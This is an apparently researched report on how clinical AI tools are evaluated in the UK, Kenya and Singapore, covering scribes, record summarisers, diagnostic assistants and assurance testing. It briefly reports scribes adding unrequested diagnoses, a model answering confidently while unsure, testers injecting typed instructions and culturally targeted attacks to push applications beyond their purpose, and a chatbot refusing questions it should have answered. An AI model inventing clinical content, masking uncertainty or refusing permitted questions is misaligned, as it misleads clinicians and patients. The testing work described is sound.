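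### How a scribe drifts into decision support

A fairly small update can turn an AI scribe into a medical device. Under the MHRA's guidance, software that suggests the code for asthma because the doctor said "asthma" is not a device. If an update lets it infer asthma from a wheeze and an inhaler, it has started to suggest diagnoses. In their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA tell NHS organisations to have a process for reviewing any new function that might change a product's status.

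Clinicians can cause the same shift by typing an instruction into the context box, such as asking for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The language model can also add a diagnosis that nobody requested. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against this, but does not consider that misuse or unintended output alone gives a product a new intended purpose. Device law therefore covers a scribe designed and carefully tested to suggest diagnoses, but may not cover one that sometimes invents them by accident.

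### TORTUS tests its own filter

TORTUS investigated this kind of drift in the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers test their products to explore unsettled regulatory questions, with help from the MHRA and outside experts. Four products completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) presents the second phase's results. The MHRA helped shape the questions and advised on methods, but TORTUS ran the tests and wrote its own case study. In Singapore, by contrast, outside testers examined Changi General Hospital's summariser.

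TORTUS tested two safety features. The Shell compares a draft note with the transcript and any typed context, then removes or rewrites statements that neither supports. The Context Guardrail blocks typed instructions that go beyond the product's purpose. The company processed the same consultations with both features on, both off, and each on alone.

For the virtual tests, it had about 490 consultations, mostly public simulations by clinicians, students and actors, and analysed 100 of them. It also added typed text designed to push the scribe beyond its purpose. For the real-world tests, it reprocessed actual consultations in the background, without changing the notes clinicians used. The main analysis covered risky text in 580 of these consultations, and a broader analysis covered all unsupported text in 1,745.

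TORTUS measured precision by splitting each note into chunks:

Precision = chunks supported by the transcript or typed context / all chunks

A note with 50 chunks, one of them unsupported, has a precision of 98%. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other clinical decision. The table gives the average share of chunks in a note that it judged risky:

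| Safety features | Virtual tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Guardrail only | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Shell only | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Both on | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The case study's text gives the last figure as 1.3%. Based on that figure, the two features together cut risky text by about 86% in the virtual tests and 55% in real use.

Part of the difference arises because TORTUS put a typed instruction into every virtual consultation, which gave the Guardrail something to block, whereas real users rarely type such instructions. But the Shell alone cut risky text by 82% in the virtual tests and only 62% in real use, so the Guardrail can't explain the whole gap.

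Real consultations are also messier, with people interrupting each other, children talking in the background, and clinicians using hundreds of different templates. Many of the virtual consultations existed only as written transcripts, so those tests didn't include speech recognition. TORTUS suspects that audio, transcripts and templates explain why real notes varied more in quality, but it didn't test these factors separately. A hospital that relied on the virtual result would have expected 0.3% of chunks to be risky, when the rate in real consultations was about four times as high.

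### What the TORTUS figures leave out

A small share of risky chunks can affect many notes. With both features on, 20% of real notes still contained at least one risky chunk, compared with 39% when both were off. At the 20% rate, a hospital department that produces 1,000 notes a week would have 200 to correct.

Most of those 200 errors might be harmless. GPT-5.2 flagged one note for including standard advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. With both features off, about 3.0% of chunks in real notes were unsupported and 2.9% were risky, so GPT-5.2 seems to have flagged nearly all unsupported text. These averages come from different samples, but they suggest that it did little to separate dangerous inventions from trivial ones.

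In the virtual results with both features on, 0.3% of notes had a risky chunk about a diagnosis, 1% had one about a prescription and 12% had one of another kind. The last figure can't be quite right, because TORTUS reports elsewhere that only 10% of those notes had any risky chunk.

The precision measure misses transcription errors and omissions. It compares the note with the transcript, so if the speech software wrongly transcribes a word as "hydralazine", a note that says "hydralazine" counts as fully supported. A filter that deletes doubtful text can raise precision while making the note less complete. TORTUS reported only precision, although its software also calculates recall, which measures omissions.

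Using one language model to judge another adds some uncertainty. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), which covers the Airlock's first phase, had already identified a risk of "circularity", in which the judge reinforces errors instead of independently checking for them. TORTUS also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that a filter like the one it sells should be considered for all scribes. Still, running the same consultations with and without the filter is a sound design, and the effect is large enough that the Shell very probably reduces unsupported text.

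Hospitals would struggle to check old notes themselves. TORTUS doesn't routinely keep recordings, transcripts or notes, and it stores the ones that fail its quality checks for at most 14 days. This protects patients' privacy, but nobody can later compare a disputed note with what was said. Experts at an Airlock workshop discussed keeping the audio for this reason.

### Forty-nine questions about a summary

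Safe Summarisation, a prototype from NHS England, condenses the many notes that staff write during a hospital stay. The software first copies relevant quotations from the notes and checks that each one appears there. A language model then writes a summary in four sections, covering what the patient reported, what staff found, their assessment and the plan. The software also lists points for the user to check. The user can accept each section, edit it or ask for a person to rewrite it.

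NHS England tested the prototype on synthetic notes, which are computer-generated records of patients who don't exist. These are easy to share, and testers can plant problems in them, but they can't show how the software performs on notes from a real ward. NHS England also acknowledges that its tests didn't involve clinicians working under time pressure or use across several hospitals.

Part of the testing used questions to score the summaries. Clinicians read synthetic records, decided which facts a good summary should contain, and wrote 49 questions to check whether those facts were there. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and a program scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. A score above 0.7 indicates strong agreement. A score below 0.4 means the summary has probably lost or invented something, and a person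 should check it.

For example, the question might be "What is the patient allergic to?" If the model finds "penicillin" in the notes but no answer in the summary, the score is 0. The method can therefore catch omissions, which TORTUS's precision measure can't.

The reference answers used to score summaries come from a language model, so a correct summary can get a low score if that model misreads the notes. A similarity score may also be too high when two answers differ by a single important word, as "likely pneumonia" and "confirmed pneumonia" do. A fixed list of questions can't cover an unusual fact that nobody thought to ask about.

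Clinicians wrote the questions, but the main case study doesn't compare the software's summaries with summaries that clinicians wrote. That comparison would matter to a hospital deciding whether to use the software. Busy doctors also leave things out, so a summary that omits one fact in twenty could be better or worse than theirs.

### When the supplier changes the model

NHS England tested the effect of a model update by replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and running both on the same two weeks of synthetic notes. A language model scored the summaries for qualities such as completeness and readability. The team then compared the scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions:

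D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of summaries that score x or less. Suppose 40% of the old model's summaries score 3 or less for readability, and 55% of the new model's do, a gap of 15 percentage points. If that is the largest gap at any score, chance could easily produce it with 100 summaries from each model, but almost certainly not with 1,000. The test doesn't show whether the change matters to patients.

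The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise, but harder to read. NHS England had set a criterion that no measure should get significantly worse, so on a strict reading the newer model failed. The team sensibly took the result as a reason to use human judgement, but a hospital should decide in advance who will make that judgement and what they may overrule.

The gain in completeness is also doubtful. The completeness scores varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the software and the scoring 500 times. Nobody had calibrated the judge, and the team concluded that its measure of completeness was probably inadequate.

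A comparison of the two models' designs showed that the older one more often refused to process sensitive material. The newer model might therefore extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that earlier summaries left out, and average scores could hide this change. Tests of the old version would provide little information about how the software handles those passages. NHS England recommended separate tests on such notes and a clinical review of any new kind of content.

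Even a small change in instructions can affect the summaries a model writes. Telling the model to write as a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, and telling it to write as an administrative assistant made them more readable. A hospital that retests only when the supplier changes the model would miss such effects.

NHS England also tested whether monitoring would detect drift, in this case a new disease appearing halfway through a four-week period. The scores didn't change. The model could infer the unfamiliar term's meaning from the symptoms around it, and the disease was new to the judge too. Completeness fell only after the team deleted the symptoms and other details from those patients' notes. The team concluded that monitoring the incoming notes for anything unexpected and getting rapid user feedback would work better than relying on the judge.

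### Change plans agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan is meant to make updates safer without requiring a full new approval for each one. The manufacturer specifies which changes it may make, how it will test them, what results are acceptable and how it will return to the old version if something goes wrong. A plan might allow a switch to a newer model from the same developer if the question scores don't fall and clinicians find no new hazard.

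The Safe Summarisation tests suggest that such a plan is workable, at least in a simulation. The hardest problem is cumulative change. Ten updates could each pass a comparison with the previous version, yet together leave the hospital with software quite unlike the version it first validated. Comparing every update with the original version as well would help.

The UK's draft rules on these plans cover only products that an approved body oversees. They leave out Class I devices, including Safe Summarisation if NHS England certifies it as planned, and scribes that aren't devices. Hospitals using these products rely on their contracts for protection. The joint letter tells NHS organisations to secure rights to monitor performance and deal with new risks, including when the AI model changes. A good contract would also require the supplier to give advance notice of changes and keep the old version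 available while the hospital repeats its tests. The hospital can reuse its test cases and questions after an update, but it needs new results.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

The MHRA and NHS England both leave the final check to the clinician. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints from doctors and patient advocates that this makes doctors judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Neither Airlock case study measured how many errors clinicians catch, because TORTUS examined notes without counting clinicians' later corrections and NHS England's tests did not include working clinicians.

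The number of errors that enter the records depends heavily on the share that clinicians catch. In the department with 200 faulty notes a week, if each faulty note contains one error, 40 errors a week enter the records when clinicians catch 80% of them, and 100 when they catch half.

Some evidence suggests that review can weaken in practice. During the Airlock pilot, testers monitoring an AI medical device at two hospitals reviewed 180 reports and found a pattern of over-reliance at one hospital. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the clinicians' level of experience contributed. The study was small, but those conditions are common in hospitals.

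NHS England has tried using edit depth, the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary, to measure how carefully users review summaries. In a related project, edit depth detected a change to the model that made the summaries seem worse to users. But users may be editing less because the summaries have improved or because they have stopped reading carefully. A hospital could tell the difference by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many its staff find.

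Reviewing notes also takes up some of the time that scribes are mainly bought to save. If a scribe saves four minutes of writing and a careful check takes three, a clinician saves one minute by following the rules and nearly four by skimming. In 2025 the UK government promoted scribes with claims that emergency departments could see more people, appointments were shorter and clinicians could give patients more attention. These benefits matter if the claims hold up, but they don't show that the notes are accurate.

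Clinicians who check a scribe's note took part in the conversation, so they may notice an invented symptom. An omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page points to it. People who use a record summary, however, may never have met the patient. Safe Summarisation is also for administrators and clinical coders, who may lack the medical knowledge to recognise a plausible error.

Eastern Eye cites a University of Edinburgh study which found that patients could be less willing to disclose sensitive information, such as a history of substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the conversation. Comparing the note with the consultation won't reveal this loss, because a scribe could record every word correctly and the doctor would still know less than before. Hospitals can't avoid the problem by concealing the scribe, because they have to be open with patients.

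British rules may change again. In September 2026 an independent commission made 44 recommendations in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). They include continuous monitoring of AI products after approval, penalties for developers whose products fall short, and supervised trials of new models before wider use. England's health safety investigators are also examining AI scribes in hospitals and expect to report in summer 2027, according to MedDeviceGuide, a blog about device regulation.

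## Clinical assistants that pass tests: what trials in use found

Clinical assistants advise patients or clinicians, for example on a diagnosis, a drug or whether to go to hospital, whereas scribes mostly record what doctors and patients say. Language models now do well on written tests of this work, but trials with people have had more mixed results. People leave out facts that a test would supply, and they don't always act on good advice.

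### How HealthBench scores an answer

In HealthBench, the OpenAI test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 67.1%, the model replies to the final user message in a written conversation. The marking criteria come from 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*, and a typical conversation has 11 criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader decides only whether the reply meets it.

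Score = points for criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a man of 58 writes that he has had pressure in his chest for half an hour. Here are some invented criteria and two replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Lists what to tell medical staff | 4 | Not met | Met |
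| Uses plain language | 4 | Met | Met |
| Score | 24 available | 58% | 58% |

Reply A could save his life, while reply B leaves him to work out what to do. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical test, describes HealthBench's scoring as "compensatory" because points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another. A hospital that sees only the total can't tell how often a model gives replies like B.

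A language model, GPT-4.1, does the marking. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That level of agreement is good enough for ranking models, but doctors disagree quite often.

By May 2026, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, beat physician-written answers in all five categories of its own tests (The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*). HealthBench has also become less useful for choosing between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 models, dropped it because it barely separated the eight models tested.

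HealthBench Professional is a set of 525 cases that OpenAI selected from about 15,000 conversations between clinicians and models. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 out of 100 on cases about communicating with patients, 63.6 on clinical decisions and 56.3 on medical calculations. The scores are shares of the available points, adjusted for length, so 56.3 doesn't mean that Astra got 56% of the calculations right.

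Small details of the set-up can also affect scores. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends a second message that refines the question. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI's reference code passes only the last message to the model. The model can then lose points for not using facts from the first message, which it never received.

Another test in the comparison, PhysicianBench, is stricter. The model has to find information in a simulated records system, place orders and document its work, and a case counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. The ten best models failed about 14% of the checkpoints. If a model passes each checkpoint 86% of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete a case with seven checkpoints about 35% of the time.

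None of the five tests the researchers kept is mainly about helping patients or the public. HealthBench includes questions from patients, but the patient's side of the conversation is already written.

### When members of the public ask

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when people have to write their own questions. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They drew up ten medical scenarios with doctors and recruited 1,298 people in Britain to read them. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

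The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no human user involved, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average but chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions, at 99.2%, but chose the right level of care only 48.8% of the time.

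People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) compares using the models with an ordinary internet search.

The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain after takeaway food but not where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted this.

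The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Even when a model's replies included the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer. A typical conversation produced about two possible conditions, and only about a third of all those suggested were right, so users still had to choose between them without medical training.

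Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with another language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A supplier that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well it will work.

The study is limited because its participants weren't ill. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts without checking a page of text, but may also be too frightened to describe it clearly. The three models are also old, all dating from 2024. A newer model may ask where the pain is before it suggests anything, which would address the most common problem in the transcripts. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists recognising when more context is needed among the qualities OpenAI wants in a health answer. The 2024 failure rate therefore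 shouldn't be applied to a 2026 chatbot. Nor should a 2026 test score, because a better model would still need a user who reads the answer and acts on it.

Medical training doesn't ensure that people using a model do as well as the model alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

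### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Most patients at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda designed its assistant, AI Consult, so that clinicians wouldn't have to ask it anything. An earlier version waited for the clinician to click a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

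The second version runs in the background. When a clinician fills in a field such as "diagnosis" and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open or ignore it. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

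Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Testing GPT-4o on medical questions would not reveal these problems.

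*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the assistant in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. Of those who took part, 57 had access and 49 did not. Their patients made 39,579 visits according to the paper's tables, although the abstract gives 39,849, apparently by mistake.

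The researchers sent a random sample of 5,666 visit records to 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the assistant. Here are the results for the main study period:

| Type of error | Relative fall with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Based on these figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is a worthwhile improvement for a tool that costs little to run, but by the physicians' standards, clinicians who had the assistant still gave nearly half of their patients faulty treatment.

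### What the error figures measure

The physicians judged the care from written records alone. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement could come from better notes about the same care. History-taking errors fell most, and whether reviewers find these errors is especially likely to depend on what the clinician writes down. The falls in wrong medication are harder to explain this way.

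The physicians also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Since they didn't know which group they were judging, their disagreement probably made the benefit harder to detect rather than creating a false one. When GPT-4.1 did the same marking, it found a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with the 13% found by the physicians. A hospital that used only an AI grader to save money might therefore overestimate how much the assistant reduces errors.

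Staff training seems to have mattered as much as the software. In the first month, clinicians had introductory training but little follow-up, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda found that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. It then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers and recognised those who used the assistant well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

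Penda also made the software faster during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Either way, the study measured the combined effect of the assistant and a management campaign. A hospital that buys the software and only emails staff about it can expect a result closer to the first month's.

The study did not show that patients recovered better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the assistant's advice had actively caused harm.

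OpenAI, which sells the underlying model, paid for the study. Its staff co-wrote the paper, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who marked the records. The random assignment and blind marking offer some protection against bias, but a buyer would reasonably want an independent trial.

### A trial that followed the patients

That trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

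The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference probably changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Because the estimate depends so much on adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit.

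The trial could detect only a large effect, because the researchers had designed it expecting treatment failures to fall by half. They concluded that any real benefit is probably modest. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor infection recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so a large drop in errors could still reduce treatment failures only slightly.

Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the assistant prompted her to find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A missed defect like that might not count as a treatment failure if nobody noticed it for months. This is only one case, though, and the trial was designed to avoid relying on such stories.

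Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the assistant were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this improvement in its headline, but mentions the lack of a significant change in patient outcomes only in the text below. A purchasing manager who reads only the headline might miss the result on outcomes.

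The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the assistant. Making clinicians follow every alert would be a bad solution, because about one alert in 24 was unsafe or inappropriate.

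AI Consult cost about $0.04 per patient in model fees, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. These figures don't establish a net saving because they leave out the cost of the records software, the coaching and the staff who maintain the instructions.

Other trials have measured outcomes that are easier to change. In a 2026 trial that Agweyu and colleagues cite, Tao and colleagues had a chatbot interview patients before they saw a specialist, and the consultations were more than a quarter shorter. Shorter consultations would help a crowded hospital, but they don't show that the specialists made better decisions.

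### Performance without the tool

Clinicians who use AI may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI is image-recognition software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, not a language model.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced the software, looking only at colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At those rates, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

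*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind. It notes that the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and that differences in patients or season might explain the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Even so, the fall is large for doctors with this much experience, and a hospital can't rule out a similar one by testing the software, however accurate it is.

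AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study used past results from only six doctors. Trainees may learn what to look for when the software marks a growth, even if experts who use it may look less carefully.

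Penda's clinicians seem to have learned something too. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. But clinicians in the AI group still had the assistant and knew it was checking their work. Penda would have to switch it off for a while and measure their errors to find out whether they had become better clinicians.

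### What a hospital can find out before buying

A hospital considering an assistant like AI Consult that runs on a 2026 model can use HealthBench scores to help reject a weak model, and scores by task to help decide where to look for problems. But the scores can't show whether the hospital's records contain the facts the model needs or whether its staff will read the alerts.

A hospital can next test the model at low cost on questions based on local cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 such cases, and physicians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. This kind of test can reveal advice that doesn't suit local diseases or drugs, but the model still receives a tidy written case. If patients will use the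 assistant, the hospital should also watch them use it, as Bean and colleagues did.

The hospital could then run a silent trial, as others did with the sepsis alert. Such a trial measures how many alerts would appear and how many would be wrong, but not how staff would respond.

Measuring the response requires giving the assistant to some clinicians and not others, preferably at random. The size of such a trial depends heavily on the outcome it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%, a hospital would need experts to mark roughly 1,800 records. For the same chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%, it would need about 32,000 patients. Both figures allow for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results.

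Many hospitals could run the first trial, but few could run the second alone, so most will have to buy without knowing whether the assistant improves patients' health. They can share an outcome trial with other hospitals, or rely on one from elsewhere if the patients, staff and level of coaching are similar. The Kenyan trial tested a model from May 2025 in private urban clinics that already audited their care. A hospital with weaker standards might gain more from an assistant, but it might also lack managers like those who persuaded Penda's clinicians to use theirs.

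## Singapore's outside tests of 17 generative AI applications

Few banks or hospitals employ people who know how to test an application built on a language model, so some hire outside testers. In February 2025 Singapore launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how such testing works in practice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's technology industry, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. By May they had matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms.

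Each application had to use a language model or a multimodal model, which also handles images or sound, and be live or intended for live use. The testers had to come from outside and test the whole application rather than the model alone. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public.

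The foundation calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five had built their applications for other businesses to use. One was Tookitaki, which makes an assistant for staff who investigate money laundering. The outside test gives a bank that buys the assistant better evidence than a model's benchmark score, but the bank still needs a test on its own customers and alerts.

### Choosing the risk, metric, data and evaluator

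Each deployer and tester had to decide which risk to test, how to measure it, what data to feed into the application, and who or what would judge the output.

Standard Chartered, an international bank, entered an application that drafts emails for wealth managers to send to clients. The main risk was an email that broke the rules on investment advice. The bank and its tester, PwC, identified this risk by rating each item on a long list of generative AI risks. Changi Airport and its testers started instead with what mattered to the airport and its passengers. The foundation considers the bank's approach more reassuring where regulation matters and the airport's approach often faster.

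PwC measured how often the emails contained hallucinations (invented statements) and contradictions. Suppose a client's file lists a bond fund and doesn't mention retirement. An email that calls the fund a share fund contradicts the file, while one that begins "as you approach retirement" makes a claim that the file neither supports nor contradicts. Some standard "faithfulness" metrics count only contradictions and others count both kinds of error, so a bank needs to know which type of metric it is using.

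The tester also checked whether the application wrote similar emails when it received the same input twice. It used cosine similarity, for which software typically converts each text into a long list of numbers, here called a and b:

Cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score near 1 means the texts are alike. The measure helps spot erratic output, but like the similarity scores in NHS England's tests, it can miss a change in a single important word. Two drafts can also score near 1 when both contain the same errors.

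The testers needed many realistic and varied client situations as test data, and writing them took considerable effort and knowledge of wealth management, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025). They used another language model as the evaluator, with instructions written for the bank's requirements.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes FinMate, Tookitaki's assistant, which gathers information about a suspicious payment and drafts a narrative for the investigator. The main risk was inaccuracy, so the testing firm Resaro checked whether each narrative contained the right amounts, dates, names and critical instructions. If a narrative should contain ten facts and FinMate includes nine, eight of them correct, its precision is 8/9 (89%) and its recall is 8/10 (80%). Neither figure shows whether a missing fact was a minor date or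 the account that received the money.

To test how the anti-money laundering assistant would handle the messy records found in a bank, Resaro took 100 ordinary queries and removed values, inserted errors and made the numbers inconsistent. A language model extracted the facts so that Resaro could compare them. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* is Resaro's own account of the work, and Resaro has reason to present such tests well because it sells them.

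The testers rarely used public benchmarks, except for general risks such as toxic content. For a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia, the testing firm AIDX wrote attacks aimed at local religious and racial sensitivities, which a general benchmark might have missed. Changi Airport also measured the share of refused questions that its chatbot should have answered.

### Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy summaries

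Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built an application for patients who have had a colonoscopy. It reads the doctor's report and the lab report on any tissue removed. A version of Anthropic's Claude extracts key facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths in the bowel), and writes a summary. It also recommends when the patient should return, following guidelines from a group of American specialist societies.

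The hospital hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic score it could trust. It had been using a ready-made metric from an open-source toolkit. Such metrics may give every fact equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps can still score well.

SoftServe, the outside tester, replaced the single score with several checks, described in an AI Verify Foundation case study. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports from past patients. Its staff and medical experts prepared the correct answers (the ground truth) for eight facts and the final recommendation. The hospital then changed its instructions to the application so that it produced the eight facts as labelled fields instead of a paragraph. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as rules in the Python programming language, so that a script could derive the recommendation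 from any set of facts.

The scripts compared the application's facts and recommendations with the ground truth. They also checked whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application itself had extracted, and looked for impossible combinations, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) in a patient with no adenomas.

The four cases below use a simplified, invented rule to show what these checks can find. Under the rule, patients should return after three years if they had at least five adenomas or any adenoma of 10 mm or more, and after seven years otherwise. In every case the largest adenoma really measured 12 mm, so the right answer is three years.

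| Adenomas | Size extracted | Recommendation | Facts right? | Recommendation right? | Follows from extracted facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 mm | 3 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8 mm | 7 years | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 12 mm | 7 years | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 8 mm | 3 years | No | Yes | No |

In the first case, the application misreads the size but still correctly recommends a return in three years, because the patient has six adenomas. A tester who checked only the recommendation would miss the error. In the second case, the same misreading delays the next colonoscopy by four years. In the third, the application misapplies the rule, which needs a different fix. In the fourth, two errors cancel out.

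SoftServe found some correct recommendations that were based on wrong facts. It thought some patients probably met several criteria at once, as in the first case. It also suspected the hospital's instructions might be overfitted, meaning fitted so closely to familiar reports that they would work less well on others. SoftServe didn't investigate which explanation was right.

The checks had weaknesses. The Python rules didn't cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch could result from a gap in the script. SoftServe also planned to check whether the ground-truth recommendations followed from the ground-truth facts, but did not do so during the pilot. The hospital's version with labelled fields differed slightly from the version that wrote paragraphs, and NHS England found in tests of its own summariser that small changes in instructions can affect what a model writes.

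One finding in the case study looks circular. SoftServe suggests that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight together. But the comparison used the facts extracted one at a time as its reference answers, so that method was bound to score higher.

Checking individual facts still seems well worthwhile. If an application gets each fact right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all eight facts right in only about 85% of reports. SoftServe recommended showing the source text for each fact so that a reviewer could check it quickly. It also proposed sending cases to a person when the model reports low confidence. That works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, but Anthropic found many cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure.

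### Time and test data

The Changi test took the hospital and SoftServe about 30 hours. Many of the other pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. That is little time compared with what clinicians spent on Hyperscribe's marking criteria. But the participants spent much of it deciding what to test, and most then ran only a few hundred test cases. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or even hundreds of thousands.

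Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Many applications did work that nobody had automated before, so there were few past examples with known answers. Changi had records, but experts had to add the correct answers before a script could use them.

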